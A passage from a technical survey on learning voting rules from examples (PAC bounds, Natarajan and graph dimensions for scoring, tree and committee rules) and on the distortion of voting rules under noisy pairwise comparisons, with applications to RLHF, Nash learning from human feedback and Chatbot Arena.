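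Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein began this line of work in *Automated Design of Voting Rules by Learning from Examples* (2006), and Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues extended it in *The learnability of voting rules* (2009). They consider a designer who can name the right winner for any preference profile, perhaps with great effort, but can't write down her rule. By Young's theorem, if her choices treat all voters equally and all alternatives equally, and are consistent and continuous, she is using a scoring rule even if she doesn't know the scores.

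### Probably approximately correct

The standard model for this task is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A hidden target rule f* belongs to a known class F. The learner sees t profiles, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, each with the winner that f* elects. She then chooses a rule f, and her error is the probability that it elects the wrong winner in a new profile:

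$$\text{err}(f) = \Pr_{\vec\sigma \sim D}\left[f(\vec\sigma) \ne f^*(\vec\sigma)\right].$$

The class is PAC-learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of examples ensures that the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ, whatever D and f* are. It is efficiently learnable if the computation also takes polynomial time.

All mistakes count equally here, whether the wrong winner is almost as good as the right one or far worse. In return, the learner needs fewer examples, because some rule in the class makes no mistakes at all. Suppose she picks any rule that fits all t examples. A rule with an error above ε fits them all with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t \le e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so for a finite class it is enough to have

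$$t \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|F|}{\delta}.$$

With ten alternatives and ε and δ both 0.05, 104 examples are enough to choose k for k-approval. The corresponding bound for sampled utilities was about 4,700 elections. The bound here is smaller because it scales with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which depends on the assumption that the target rule belongs to the class.

### Two dimensions

Infinite classes again need a measure of variety. There are two common ways to extend shattering to elections with many possible winners.

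A class N-shatters a set of profiles if there are two functions, g₁ and g₂, that disagree on the winner of every profile in the set, and for every subset S, some rule in the class agrees with g₁ on S and with g₂ on the rest. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that the class N-shatters.

A class of voting rules G-shatters a set of profiles if it contains a rule g such that, for every subset S of the set, some rule in the class agrees with g on S and differs from g on every profile in the rest of the set. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set that the class G-shatters. Every N-shattered set is also G-shattered, so the graph dimension is at least as large as the Natarajan dimension.

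With scores 1, s and 0, the winners of the friends' film and restaurant votes change from (a, a) to (b, a) to (b, c) to (c, c) as s rises. Let g be the rule that elects (b, a). Then (a, a) agrees with g only on the restaurant, (b, c) only on the film, and (c, c) on neither, so the class G-shatters the two votes. It does not N-shatter them, because that would need two film winners that each occur with the same two restaurant winners, and only b occurs with both a and c.

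Caragiannis and Fehrs use a theorem by Amit Daniely and co-authors that puts the necessary number of examples between

$$C_1\,\frac{D_N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad C_2\,\frac{D_G \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $D_N$ is the Natarajan dimension, $D_G$ is the graph dimension, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The notation in the older papers can mislead. Procaccia and colleagues, and Boutilier and colleagues after them, write $D_G$ for the "generalized dimension", which is the Natarajan dimension.

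### Scoring rules

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the Natarajan dimension of scoring rules for m alternatives is between m − 3 and m. They break ties in favour of the alternative that more voters rank first, then the one that more voters rank second, and so on.

For the upper bound, suppose that the class N-shatters m + 1 profiles. For profile k, let $v_k$ be the vector whose l-th entry is the number of voters who rank g₁'s winner in place l, minus the number who rank g₂'s winner there. With scores $\vec s$, g₁'s winner gets $v_k \cdot \vec s$ more points than g₂'s, so the rule can elect g₁'s winner only if $v_k \cdot \vec s \ge 0$ and g₂'s only if $v_k \cdot \vec s \le 0$.

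The m + 1 vectors have m entries each, so one of them is a linear combination of the others, say $v_1 = \sum_k \beta_k v_k$. Shattering requires a rule, with score vector $\vec s$, that elects g₂'s winner in profile 1 and, in each other profile k, elects g₁'s winner if $\beta_k \ge 0$ and g₂'s winner if $\beta_k < 0$. The choices in the other profiles make every term $\beta_k v_k \cdot \vec s$ at least zero, so $v_1 \cdot \vec s$ is also at least zero. If ties in profile 1 go to g₁'s winner (otherwise, we swap g₁ and g₂), the rule can't elect g₂'s winner there, so the profiles can't be shattered.

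The bound on the dimension can be lowered to m − 1. Each voter ranks each of the two winners in exactly one position, so the entries of every vector add up to zero, and the same argument works with m profiles.

The lower bound uses m − 3 elections in which all voters but one submit the same ballot, with x first and y second. In election l, the last voter puts y in place l and x in place l + 1. First and second places earn equal scores, and third place earns at most half as much. Then y wins if place l earns more than place l + 1. Otherwise x and y tie, and x wins because it has more first places. The designer can choose separately for each l whether the score drops between places l and l + 1, so every combination of winners is possible. The m − 2 elections in the section on sign patterns need more voters but raise the bound by one, so in large electorates the dimension is m − 2 or m − 1.

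Scoring rules are efficiently learnable because a linear program can find, in polynomial time, scores that fit the examples. Each example requires the named winner to score at least as much as each rival, which gives m − 1 linear inequalities in the unknown scores. If a tie would go to the rival, the winner must lead by at least 1, which can always be arranged by scaling up all the scores. With sampled utilities, the problem is APX-hard because the designer also has to decide which elections to do well in and which to sacrifice, whereas here the examples determine that choice. If the target is not a scoring rule, there may be no scores that satisfy all the inequalities, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the computation is then harder.

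### Counting the scoring rules

There are infinitely many score vectors, but many define the same rule. Procaccia and colleagues count the distinct rules geometrically. Two score vectors give different rules only if they order some pair of alternatives differently in some profile. As in the previous proof, each such comparison depends on the difference, at each rank, between the numbers of voters who place the two alternatives there. These m differences are whole numbers between −n and n, so they form at most $(2n+1)^m$ possible vectors. Each vector defines a hyperplane in the m-dimensional space of scores, where the two alternatives tie.

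All score vectors inside one cell between these hyperplanes give the same rule. A vector on a hyperplane produces ties, but the tie-breaking method has the same effect as adding a tiny amount to the first score, a much tinier amount to the second, and so on, which moves the vector into a neighbouring cell. The number of cells is at most the number of hyperplanes to the power m, so there are at most

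$$(3n)^{m^2} = 2^{m^2\log_2 3n}$$

scoring rules. This is the origin of the older bound of order m² log n on the pseudo-dimension, which Boutilier and colleagues improved.

The number of rules gives a smaller sample size than the dimension, which Procaccia and colleagues use. Their theorem multiplies the dimension by the number of bits needed to write down a profile. With 100 voters, eight alternatives, and ε and δ both 0.05, it requires about 170,000 examples, while the formula for finite classes, which uses the number of rules, gives about 7,400.

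The count also shows that scoring rules can closely approximate only a small fraction of voting rules. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, in large elections, almost every voting rule disagrees with every scoring rule on at least about half of the profiles. An extreme case is "flipped veto", which elects the alternative with the most last places. No scoring rule agrees with it on more than 1/m of all profiles.

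The figure of one half overstates how well scoring rules can approximate most voting rules. With m alternatives, a voting rule whose winner is drawn at random for every profile will agree with any given scoring rule on about 1/m of the profiles, and there are too few scoring rules for one of them to do much better by chance. With ten voters and three alternatives, there are about 60 million profiles and fewer than 2 × 10^13 scoring rules. Almost every voting rule therefore agrees with every scoring rule on less than 34% of profiles.

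Almost all of those voting rules choose winners arbitrarily and no one would want to use them, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. Procaccia and colleagues leave open whether scoring rules can approximate important families of sensible rules.

### Voting trees

The second class of rules that Procaccia, Zohar and Rosenschein (2008) study in *Automated Design of Scoring Rules by Learning from Examples* is based on head-to-head contests, and they note that it hardly overlaps with scoring rules. A voting tree works like a knockout competition. Each leaf holds an alternative, and the same alternative may occupy several leaves. The two alternatives that meet at a node face a majority vote, and the winner moves up. The alternative that reaches the root wins the election.

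Suppose b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. In one half of a tree, b beats a and then loses to c. In the other half, a beats c. The final is between a and c, and a wins.

Trees of unlimited size are too flexible to learn from a reasonable number of examples. The proof uses tournaments (full sets of head-to-head results) among two alternatives, a and b, and k pairs of others. In every tournament, b beats a, a beats all the others, and b beats exactly one member of each pair. There are $2^k$ ways to choose which members b beats, and each gives a different tournament.

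A tree can test whether the actual tournament is a particular one of these. In the tree, b plays the k alternatives that it beats in that particular tournament. If b loses any of these matches, an alternative that beats b advances, and b can't win. The winner of these matches then plays a, which beats every alternative except b. So this part of the tree elects b in the chosen tournament and a in all the others. Joining several such parts gives a tree that elects b in any chosen set of tournaments and a in the rest.

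Trees on m = 2k + 2 alternatives therefore N-shatter $2^k$ tournaments. With 42 alternatives, the Natarajan dimension is over a million, and learning to within an error of 0.05 requires at least 1.3 million examples.

Trees with few leaves are much easier to learn. There are at most $k\,m^k\,C_{k-1}$ trees with k leaves or fewer, where the Catalan number $C_{k-1}$ counts the possible shapes, so the dimension is of order k log m. For 22 alternatives and 64 leaves, about 5,700 examples are enough at the usual 0.05 levels.

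Finding a voting tree that fits the examples can still be hard. Even if the learner knows the shape of the tree and some of its leaves, deciding whether the remaining leaves can be filled in to fit the examples is NP-complete. Procaccia and colleagues tried a standard solver on 20 random tournaments with 32 alternatives. Balanced trees were hard to fit, but chain-shaped trees, in which a new challenger enters at each round, were far easier.

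Neural networks can imitate rules outside both families. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reviews experiments with 20 alternatives and 25 voters, in which simple networks predicted the Borda winner with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy was at most 85% for Kemeny's rule, which elects the top alternative of the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, and 89% for Dodgson's rule, which elects the alternative that is the fewest swaps away from being a Condorcet winner. Winners under these two rules are hard to compute, so a good imitation would be useful. However, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that accuracy depends critically on how much new elections differ from the training elections in distribution and size.

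### Committees and sign patterns

Caragiannis and Fehrs study elections in which each voter approves some of the m candidates and the rule chooses a committee of k. Under an approval-based committee scoring rule, a ballot that approves y candidates, x of them on the committee, gives the committee f(x, y) points. All committees with the highest total win. If f(x, y) = x, the rule chooses the most approved candidates. If f is 1 when x is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, the rule is the Chamberlin–Courant (CC) rule, which maximises the number of voters who approve at least one committee member.

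For a committee of three from ten candidates, there are 30 values of f to learn. 120 committees are possible, and each example is labeled with the set of all winning committees, so there are 2^120 − 1 possible labels. Despite this, Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that the number of examples needed is polynomial in m and k. They count sign patterns, as Boutilier and colleagues did, but use the count to bound the graph dimension.

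Suppose the class G-shatters N profiles, with g as the reference rule. For every subset S of the profiles, there is then a rule $h_S$ that elects the same committees as g on S and a different set of committees on every other profile. For each profile j and each pair of committees C and D, consider the difference between their scores,

$$L^j_{C,D}(f) = \text{sc}_f(C, P_j) - \text{sc}_f(D, P_j),$$

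which is a linear function of the values f(x, y). There are at most $Nm^{2k}$ such functions.

Now take two subsets S and S′, and a profile j that is in S but not in S′. On this profile, $h_S$ elects the same committees as g and $h_{S'}$ does not, so one of the two rules elects a committee that the other doesn't. Pair that committee with any winner under the other rule. Let C be the one taken from the winners under $h_S$, and D the one taken from the winners under $h_{S'}$. The difference $L^j_{C,D}$ is positive or zero under $h_S$ and negative or zero under $h_{S'}$. It can't be zero under both, because then C and D would both win under both rules. The two rules therefore have different sign patterns.

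The $2^N$ rules thus produce $2^N$ patterns. Writing |X| for the number of values of f, Warren's theorem as Alon extended it gives

$$2^N \le \left(\frac{8eNm^{2k}}{|X|}\right)^{|X|}, \quad\text{and hence}\quad N \le 2|X|\log_2(8em^{2k})$$

(for N below 4|X|, the second inequality holds anyway). For three out of ten, the limit is 1,462. Since |X| is of order k(m − k), a number of examples of order

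$$\frac{|X|\,k\ln m\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. A construction much like the one for scoring rules shows that the Natarajan dimension is at least |X| − m − 1, which is 19 in the example, so order |X|/ε examples are also necessary.

The table compares this proof with the one for sampled utilities.

| | Boutilier and colleagues | Caragiannis and Fehrs |
|---|---|---|
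| Shattered objects | Utility profiles, each with a welfare threshold | Approval profiles, with a reference rule g |
| Meaning of a label | Whether expected welfare reaches the threshold | Whether the winning committees are exactly g's |
| Variables | The m scores | The values f(x, y) |
| Linear functions | Score differences between good and bad alternatives, at most dm²/4 | Score differences between all pairs of committees, at most Nm^(2k) |
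| Ties | A random choice among the tied alternatives | All tied committees win |
| Bound on the dimension | Order m log m | Order \|X\| k log m |

Ties are harder to handle with sampled utilities, where the proof needs an extra averaging step, than with committees, where a tie only produces a larger set of winners.

Neither proof can use the short linear-dependence argument that works for scoring rules. That argument relies on N-shattering, which fixes a particular winner on each side, so each label implies one linear inequality. But either a or c can win a film vote labeled "below the threshold", and a profile on which a rule differs from g can have any winners other than g's. These labels don't determine which inequality must hold, so the proofs count all the possible patterns.

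### Fitting a single example

Few examples are enough to learn a committee rule, but learning from them is computationally hard. Caragiannis and Fehrs study the basic task of deciding, for one profile and one committee, whether any rule in the class makes that committee a winner, possibly in a tie. They exclude the trivial rule that gives every committee a score of zero. The task is coW[1]-hard with the committee size k as the parameter. This is strong evidence that no algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the size of the election, for any function f.

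The proof builds an election from a graph to test whether the graph has k nodes with no edges between them. Dummy neighbours bring every original node up to the same number of edges, Δ. Each node has a candidate, and each edge has a ballot that approves the candidates of its two ends. Other ballots ensure that the target committee can win only under a rule that ignores all ballots except those with two names, and gives a committee one point for each two-name ballot that includes at least one of its members.

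Under this rule, a committee of k node candidates gets a point from every edge that touches one of its nodes. It gets kΔ points if no edge connects two of its nodes, and at most kΔ − 1 otherwise. The remaining ballots give the target committee a lead of kΔ − 1. The target therefore wins if and only if the graph has no independent set of size k.

For small committees, the linear program for scoring rules still works. With three seats and ten candidates, each example adds 119 constraints, which require the winning committee to score at least as much as each of its rivals. The theatre website has to choose 20 performances from more than 100. Even with exactly 100, there are about 5 × 10^20 possible lists, and each rival list would add a constraint. Knowing the rule doesn't remove the difficulty, because checking whether a committee wins under the CC rule is also coW[1]-hard.

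Sequential rules build a committee without comparing whole committees. They add one candidate at a time, always the one that raises the score most. In the version that Caragiannis and Fehrs study, f depends only on x. A committee wins if the rule could have added its members in some order, and each order gives a block of linear inequalities. Applying the sign-pattern argument to these blocks shows that, for a fixed δ, on the order of k² ln m · ln(1/ε)/ε examples are enough. To fit one example, the learner can solve a linear program for each of the k! orders. This is quick for five seats, but 20 seats have about 2 × 10^18 orders, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

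### Rules defined by hyperplanes

Xia puts all these rules into one framework. It represents the votes as a point with one coordinate for each possible ballot, equal to the number of voters who cast that ballot. A rule is linear if its outcome depends only on where this point lies relative to each of K fixed hyperplanes (on one side, on the other, or exactly on it). Scoring rules are linear, with one hyperplane for each pair of alternatives. The committee rules above are also linear, including the sequential ones.

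To learn an arbitrary linear rule, the learner must find the hyperplanes themselves. If there are E possible ballots, this means K · E unknown numbers. On T profiles, the positions relative to the hyperplanes are the signs of KT linear functions of these unknowns, so the same theorem limits the number of patterns. The learner must also find out which outcome goes with each of the $3^K$ combinations of positions. For Q possible outcomes, Xia's bound on the Natarajan dimension is

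$$4KE\log_2(12K) + 2\cdot 3^K\log_2 Q.$$

With five alternatives and ten hyperplanes, this upper bound is about 307,000, although scoring rules for five alternatives have a dimension of at most 4. Part of the gap reflects a true difference in dimension, since Xia also proves a lower bound that grows exponentially when K and E grow together.

The dimension is far smaller if the hyperplanes depend on a few shared parameters. Suppose each possible decision has a score that is linear in η parameters, and the rule elects all decisions with the highest score. Xia proves that the Natarajan dimension is then at most η. The proof adapts the linear-dependence argument to ties by comparing a decision that belongs to only one of the two sets of winners with a decision from the other set. The resulting bound for scoring rules is m − 1. For a committee of three from ten, only 21 of the 30 values of f are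 free, because adding a constant to all the values for one ballot size does not change the winners. The dimension is therefore between 19 and 21.

These bounds are much sharper than 1,462, but they don't replace it. Xia treats the Natarajan dimension and the number of examples as interchangeable, up to a factor that includes the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. That factor is small for single winners. But when the outcome is a set of winning committees, the logarithm is about the number of possible committees, which is 120 for committees of three from ten candidates and about 5 × 10^20 for committees of 20 from 100. The graph dimension avoids this factor, and Caragiannis and Fehrs prove a limit of about 918,000 for committees of 20 from 100.

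Xia's other general bound counts sign patterns and so escapes the problem. If η parameters determine the positions of K hyperplanes, and the learner must choose among M ways of turning positions into outcomes, the dimension is at most

$$2\eta\log_2(8eK) + 2\log_2 M.$$

Xia states this bound for the Natarajan dimension. It also holds for the graph dimension, because the proof only limits how many different behaviours the class can have on T profiles, and G-shattering those profiles also requires $2^T$ behaviours.

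The same bound applies to learning fairness requirements from examples of acceptable committees. One such requirement, the core, rules out a committee if some group of voters is large enough to deserve a certain number of seats and could fill them so that every member approves of more of the new candidates than of the committee's members. Xia considers a relaxed version with two adjustable numbers, which set how much better off the group's members must be and how large the group must be. For three seats and ten candidates, this version has dimension at most 150. If the learner instead allows a separate threshold for every committee and every set of possible ballots, the dimension exceeds 2^1000.

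## Distortion when only noisy comparisons are sampled

Designers of voting rules often have much less information than full ballots. When companies train language models on human judgments, a person typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each answer covers a single pair, and people make mistakes. The mistakes are useful because people answer almost at random when they barely care about a choice and rarely err when they care a great deal. The share of people who pick an alternative therefore depends partly on how strongly they feel, which an exact ranking hides.

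The usual description of such answers is the logistic model, also called the Bradley–Terry model. Each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The number β measures how reliably voters answer. At β = 0 they pick either alternative with equal probability, and as β grows their answers approach exact rankings. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) illustrates its results with β of about 4.6, at which a voter picks an alternative with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time. The voter picks the worse alternative 9% of the time when the utility gap is 0.5, and 39% of the time when it is 0.1.

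### What the answers reveal about intensity

Suppose each of the hundred voters from the first section compares a and b once, with β = 4.6. If all of them care only about their favourite, a gets about 51% of the answers. If the 51 supporters of a are indifferent and the 49 supporters of b care only about b, a gets about 26%. Exact ballots are the same in both cases, but the noisy answers clearly favour b in the second, where b's welfare is 66 and a's is 17.

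The information is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 0.1 lifts the better alternative's share 11 points above one half, while a gap ten times as large lifts it only 49 points, about four times as much. Many mild preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones that matter more to total welfare. If the curve were a straight line, leads would be proportional to differences in welfare, and a large electorate would always find the best alternative. Caragiannis and Procaccia's software agents vote for each alternative with probability equal to its utility, so they have this advantage.

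Near zero, the lead grows by β/4 per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it grows by only σ(β) − 1/2. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\kappa(\beta)=\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-1/2}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The distortion is about 2.34 for β = 4.6 and close to β/2 for large β. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a lower distortion if each voter answers one comparison and there are many alternatives.

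The proof uses an example in which the answers don't reveal the best alternative, a. With β = 4.6, let 2.29% of voters have utility 1 for a and 0 for everything else, and let the other 97.71% have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for everything else. In every pair, including those with a, each side then gets half the answers, so even infinitely many answers don't show which alternative is a. With 100 alternatives, any rule chooses at least one of them with probability at most 1%, and that one may be a. The welfare per voter is 0.0229 for a and 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.34.

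A second answer from each voter can make their choices distinguishable from coin tosses. If voters compare a with two other alternatives and make independent mistakes, they pick a both times in 25.6% of cases, instead of the 25% that coin tosses would give. For two or more answers per voter, the theorem therefore covers only rules that choose a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses every head-to-head contest, with probability at most 1/m. Most familiar rules meet this condition, but a rule that doesn't might have lower distortion.

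The ratio also makes the example look worse than it is, because the loss is only 0.013 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal call this a weakness of the framework, since voters compare differences in utility while distortion is a ratio.

### A lottery that reaches the limit

The maximal lottery from the section on distances has distortion of at most κ(β), so it is optimal here. A draw from it beats any given alternative with probability at least 1/2. Let o be the best alternative. For every voter and every x,

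$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(o))\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,u(o).$$

If she prefers x to o, the inequality holds because the curve is never steeper than β/4. If she likes x less, it holds because the curve then lies below the straight line joining its values at −β and 0. The left side averages at least zero over the voters and the lottery, so the welfare of o is at most κ(β) times the lottery's.

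This bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives. It rises with β, from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5.0 at β = 10, so the guarantee is worse when voters are more reliable. The guarantee also assumes an unlimited number of answers, and when β is low, it takes many answers to tell which of two alternatives is better. At β = 0.1, a utility gap of 0.1 gives the better alternative only 50.25% of the answers, and it takes about 160,000 comparisons of that pair to put this share two standard errors above one half.

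### Familiar rules under noise

Alipour and Goyal study voters who submit full rankings with the same kind of noise. Each voter adds an independent random error to each of her utilities and ranks the alternatives by the results. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the Plackett–Luce model, and the logistic formula holds for every pair of alternatives. All their results are for very large electorates.

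| Rule | Distortion is at most | Distortion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | κ(β) | κ(β) |
| Borda | 2κ(β) | about β |
| Copeland | 2κ(β) | about β |
| Plurality | the smaller of e^(2β)/β and me^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1 | about half the smaller of e^β and m |
| Plurality Veto | no bound known from this work | (β ln m)/6 |
| Random dictatorship | me^β | about m |

The lower bounds for Borda, Copeland and random dictatorship hold for large β, and the one for Plurality Veto holds only when β is in a range that widens with m.

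This is nearly the reverse of the order under exact rankings, where plurality is close to the best deterministic rule and Borda's distortion is infinite. Borda can elect a worthless alternative only if voters who don't care about it consistently rank it above others, which they can't do under the logistic model. If an alternative gets two thirds of the answers against each rival, as c does in the 99-voter election, its average utility must be at least 0.145 at β = 4.6.

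Plurality does badly because similar alternatives split the vote. Suppose there are 100 alternatives, 3% of voters like only w, and everyone else likes all the alternatives except w equally. With β = 4.6, w's supporters rank it first only half the time, because each of the other 99 alternatives has a small chance of being ranked first instead. w still gets about 1.5% of first places, while each rival gets just under 1%. Plurality therefore elects w, although each rival has 32 times its welfare and w would get only 4% of the vote against any one of them.

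The bound for Copeland improves on a simple chain of comparisons. If its winner w loses to the best alternative o, some y beats o and loses to w. Applying the two-alternative bound twice would give κ(β)². Alipour and Goyal instead measure how w and o fare against y. Write $\bar u$ for average utility, and imagine an alternative that everyone values at 0. Putting w in its place raises the share won against y by at most β/4 · $\bar u(w)$. Putting o in its place raises the share by at least (σ(β) − 1/2)($\bar u(o) - \bar u(y)$). Since w does at least as well against y as o does,

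$$\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(w)\;\ge\;\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\big(\bar u(o)-\bar u(y)\big).$$

If y has less than half of o's welfare, this gives a distortion of at most 2κ(β). If y has at least half, the direct comparison between w and y gives the same bound.

A similar argument gives an upper bound of 2κ(β) on Borda's distortion. Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of κ(β)². The newer bound is lower only when κ(β) exceeds 2, which happens when β is above about 3.8, so the older bound is better for noisier voters. The lower bound on Plurality Veto's distortion exceeds Borda's upper bound only when there are more than about 400 alternatives.

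Alipour and Goyal also prove a lower bound on the distortion of every deterministic rule that uses only pairwise margins rounded to some fixed precision. Copeland is such a rule because it uses only who beats whom. Suppose w beats y, y beats o, and o beats w, each by 50.5% to 49.5%. This can happen when about 3% of voters value y at 1 and o just below 1, another 2% value o at 1, and everyone outside the first group values w at 0.08/β. The welfare per voter is then nearly 0.05 for o and a little under 0.08/β for w. The rounded margins are the same for all three pairs, so whichever alternative the rule elects may be the one in w's position. As the margins shrink, the ratio of o's welfare to w's approaches (5/8)β. The bound holds for large β.

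The maximal lottery achieves a distortion of about β/2 by spreading its probability around the cycle. The best possible distortion for deterministic rules is still unknown, since some of them use exact margins or whole rankings.

### Training language models on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to adapt a language model to people's preferences. Developers collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward score to each response, as if one person with consistent tastes had made all the comparisons. They then train the model to produce responses with high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues treat the possible responses as alternatives and the raters as voters. Distortion compares the trained model's average utility with the best that any model equally close to the original could achieve.

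Without the closeness requirement, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, so its distortion can reach about β. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward score, gives the same outcome in this analysis.

The alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors proposed in 2024. It looks for a model whose responses raters prefer at least half the time to those of any other model close enough to the original. This is the maximal lottery with a restricted set of lotteries, and the proof above still applies. Its distortion is at most κ(β) for any rater utilities, any pairs compared and any permitted distance from the original model.

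The closeness requirement can harm RLHF much more. Suppose the original model gives responses a and b about half the time each, and almost never gives a better response, c. Suppose 2% of raters like only b, while the other 98% value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Finally, suppose c appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as a or b. With β = 4.6, raters prefer b to c 3.0% of the time and a to c only 2.5%. Comparisons with c dominate the data, so b gets a higher reward than a.

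The trained model can shift freely between a and b, but the limit keeps it from shifting to c. RLHF moves it to b, which has an average utility of 0.02. The average utility of a is 0.098, almost five times as high. Raters who compare a and b directly prefer a 60% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fitted rewards. Nash learning uses them and picks a. In a family of such examples, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If developers can also choose which responses are paired, no function of β bounds the distortion.

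All these examples depend on comparisons that include responses the original model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons use the model's own typical responses. For that case they know only the lower bound of about β. The exponential result is therefore a reason to check where comparison data come from, but weak evidence about the loss in any deployed model.

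The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one score per model to users' comparisons. Another model could be about β times as useful on average as the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because such rankings can depend heavily on which pairs of models users see.

The theory considers one prompt at a time and assumes training can produce any distribution of responses. Gölz and colleagues ask how to account for what a model learns from one prompt about another, and whether a little extra information from raters could improve on the limit of κ(β). They also want to extend the measure to fairness, since average utility can be high even when a minority is badly served.

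### Utilities that depend on features

Ge and colleagues assume exact rankings and get their extra information from the d feature weights introduced earlier, which describe each alternative and each voter. They also assume that the alternatives are varied enough for some mixture of them to match each voter's weights.

With known features, no lottery can improve on the order √d that their modified stable lottery achieves. They also propose a deterministic rule, maximum coordinate plurality, which, for each feature, picks the alternative with the highest weight on it and then holds a plurality vote among these finalists. Each voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature has at least as much weight on it, so her favourite finalist gives her a utility of at least 1/d². There are at most d finalists, so the winner is the favourite of at least n/d voters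 and has welfare at least n/d³. No alternative's welfare exceeds n, so the distortion is at most d³. No deterministic rule can do better than order d².

Plurality among all alternatives has distortion of order d · min(n, m). With ten features and at least 10,000 voters and responses, its distortion is on the order of 100,000, compared with at most 1,000 for maximum coordinate plurality.

If the rule doesn't know the features, a lottery can still guarantee a distortion of at most 4d by drawing a committee of size 2d from a stable lottery and picking one of its members at random. The harmonic lottery has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two features, every voter cares only about the first, and only one alternative has it. If there are also a million copies of an alternative that has only the second feature, the harmonic lottery picks the alternative voters want about 3.5% of the time, and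 adding more copies lowers that chance further. It is an open question whether any deterministic rule can have a bound in terms of d without knowing the features.

Solving linear programs gives the rule with the lowest distortion for a given set of ballots. An alternative's welfare is n times its inner product with the average voter's weights, so an adversary only has to choose a single average weight vector consistent with the rankings.

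Ge and colleagues tested this on MovieLens film ratings, with samples of 100 voters and 25 films, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They derived the films' features from the ratings and the statements' features from a language model's numerical representation of the text. The optimized rules necessarily had the lowest worst-case distortion, because that is the quantity they minimize. Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features d rose, even though the theoretical lower bounds increase with d. Those bounds describe the worst ballots and features for each d, and the test data were evidently much less difficult.

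### Sampling people and issues together

Another problem with comparison data is that each rater judges only a few of the questions on which a model has to act. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this with many issues and a large population. Each sample is one randomly chosen person's preference on one randomly chosen issue, with important issues more likely to be drawn. The decision must be chosen from a fixed set of packages, each of which settles every issue, as a party platform or a language model's behaviour does.

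For yes-or-no issues, Qiu picks the package that agrees with the most sampled answers. To be within 2ε of the highest possible rate of agreement with the population, with probability at least 1 − δ, a number of samples of order

$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log V+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

is enough, where V is the VC dimension of the set of packages. This is the argument used earlier for learning from full sampled utilities, with agreement in place of welfare.

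With ten party platforms, the formula for finite classes from that section requires about 4,800 answers for a total error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many people or issues there are. If the designer can settle each issue separately, V equals the number of issues, and the sample has to grow with it. A large neural network can fit almost any set of answers, so for language models the bound is probably too loose to be useful.

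Agreement is also a poor substitute for welfare. In the hundred-voter election, a has 51% agreement against b even when a's supporters are indifferent. Logistic noise would partly correct this, because indifferent people would split their answers evenly, but Qiu treats each sampled answer as the person's actual preference.

A result like Arrow's returns when issues have three or more options and the set of packages is unrestricted. Qiu proves that no method based on samples can then at once respect unanimous preferences, order any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and reliably settle on an order whenever the population isn't evenly split.

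Restrictions on the packages can remove the conflict. For instance, if a jury refuses to punish a small theft more harshly than a large one, it can always move the lighter penalty up its ranking for the small theft, but not always the harsher one. The impossibility returns if, for some issue, three or more options form a cycle in which each option can always move above the next without breaking a restriction.
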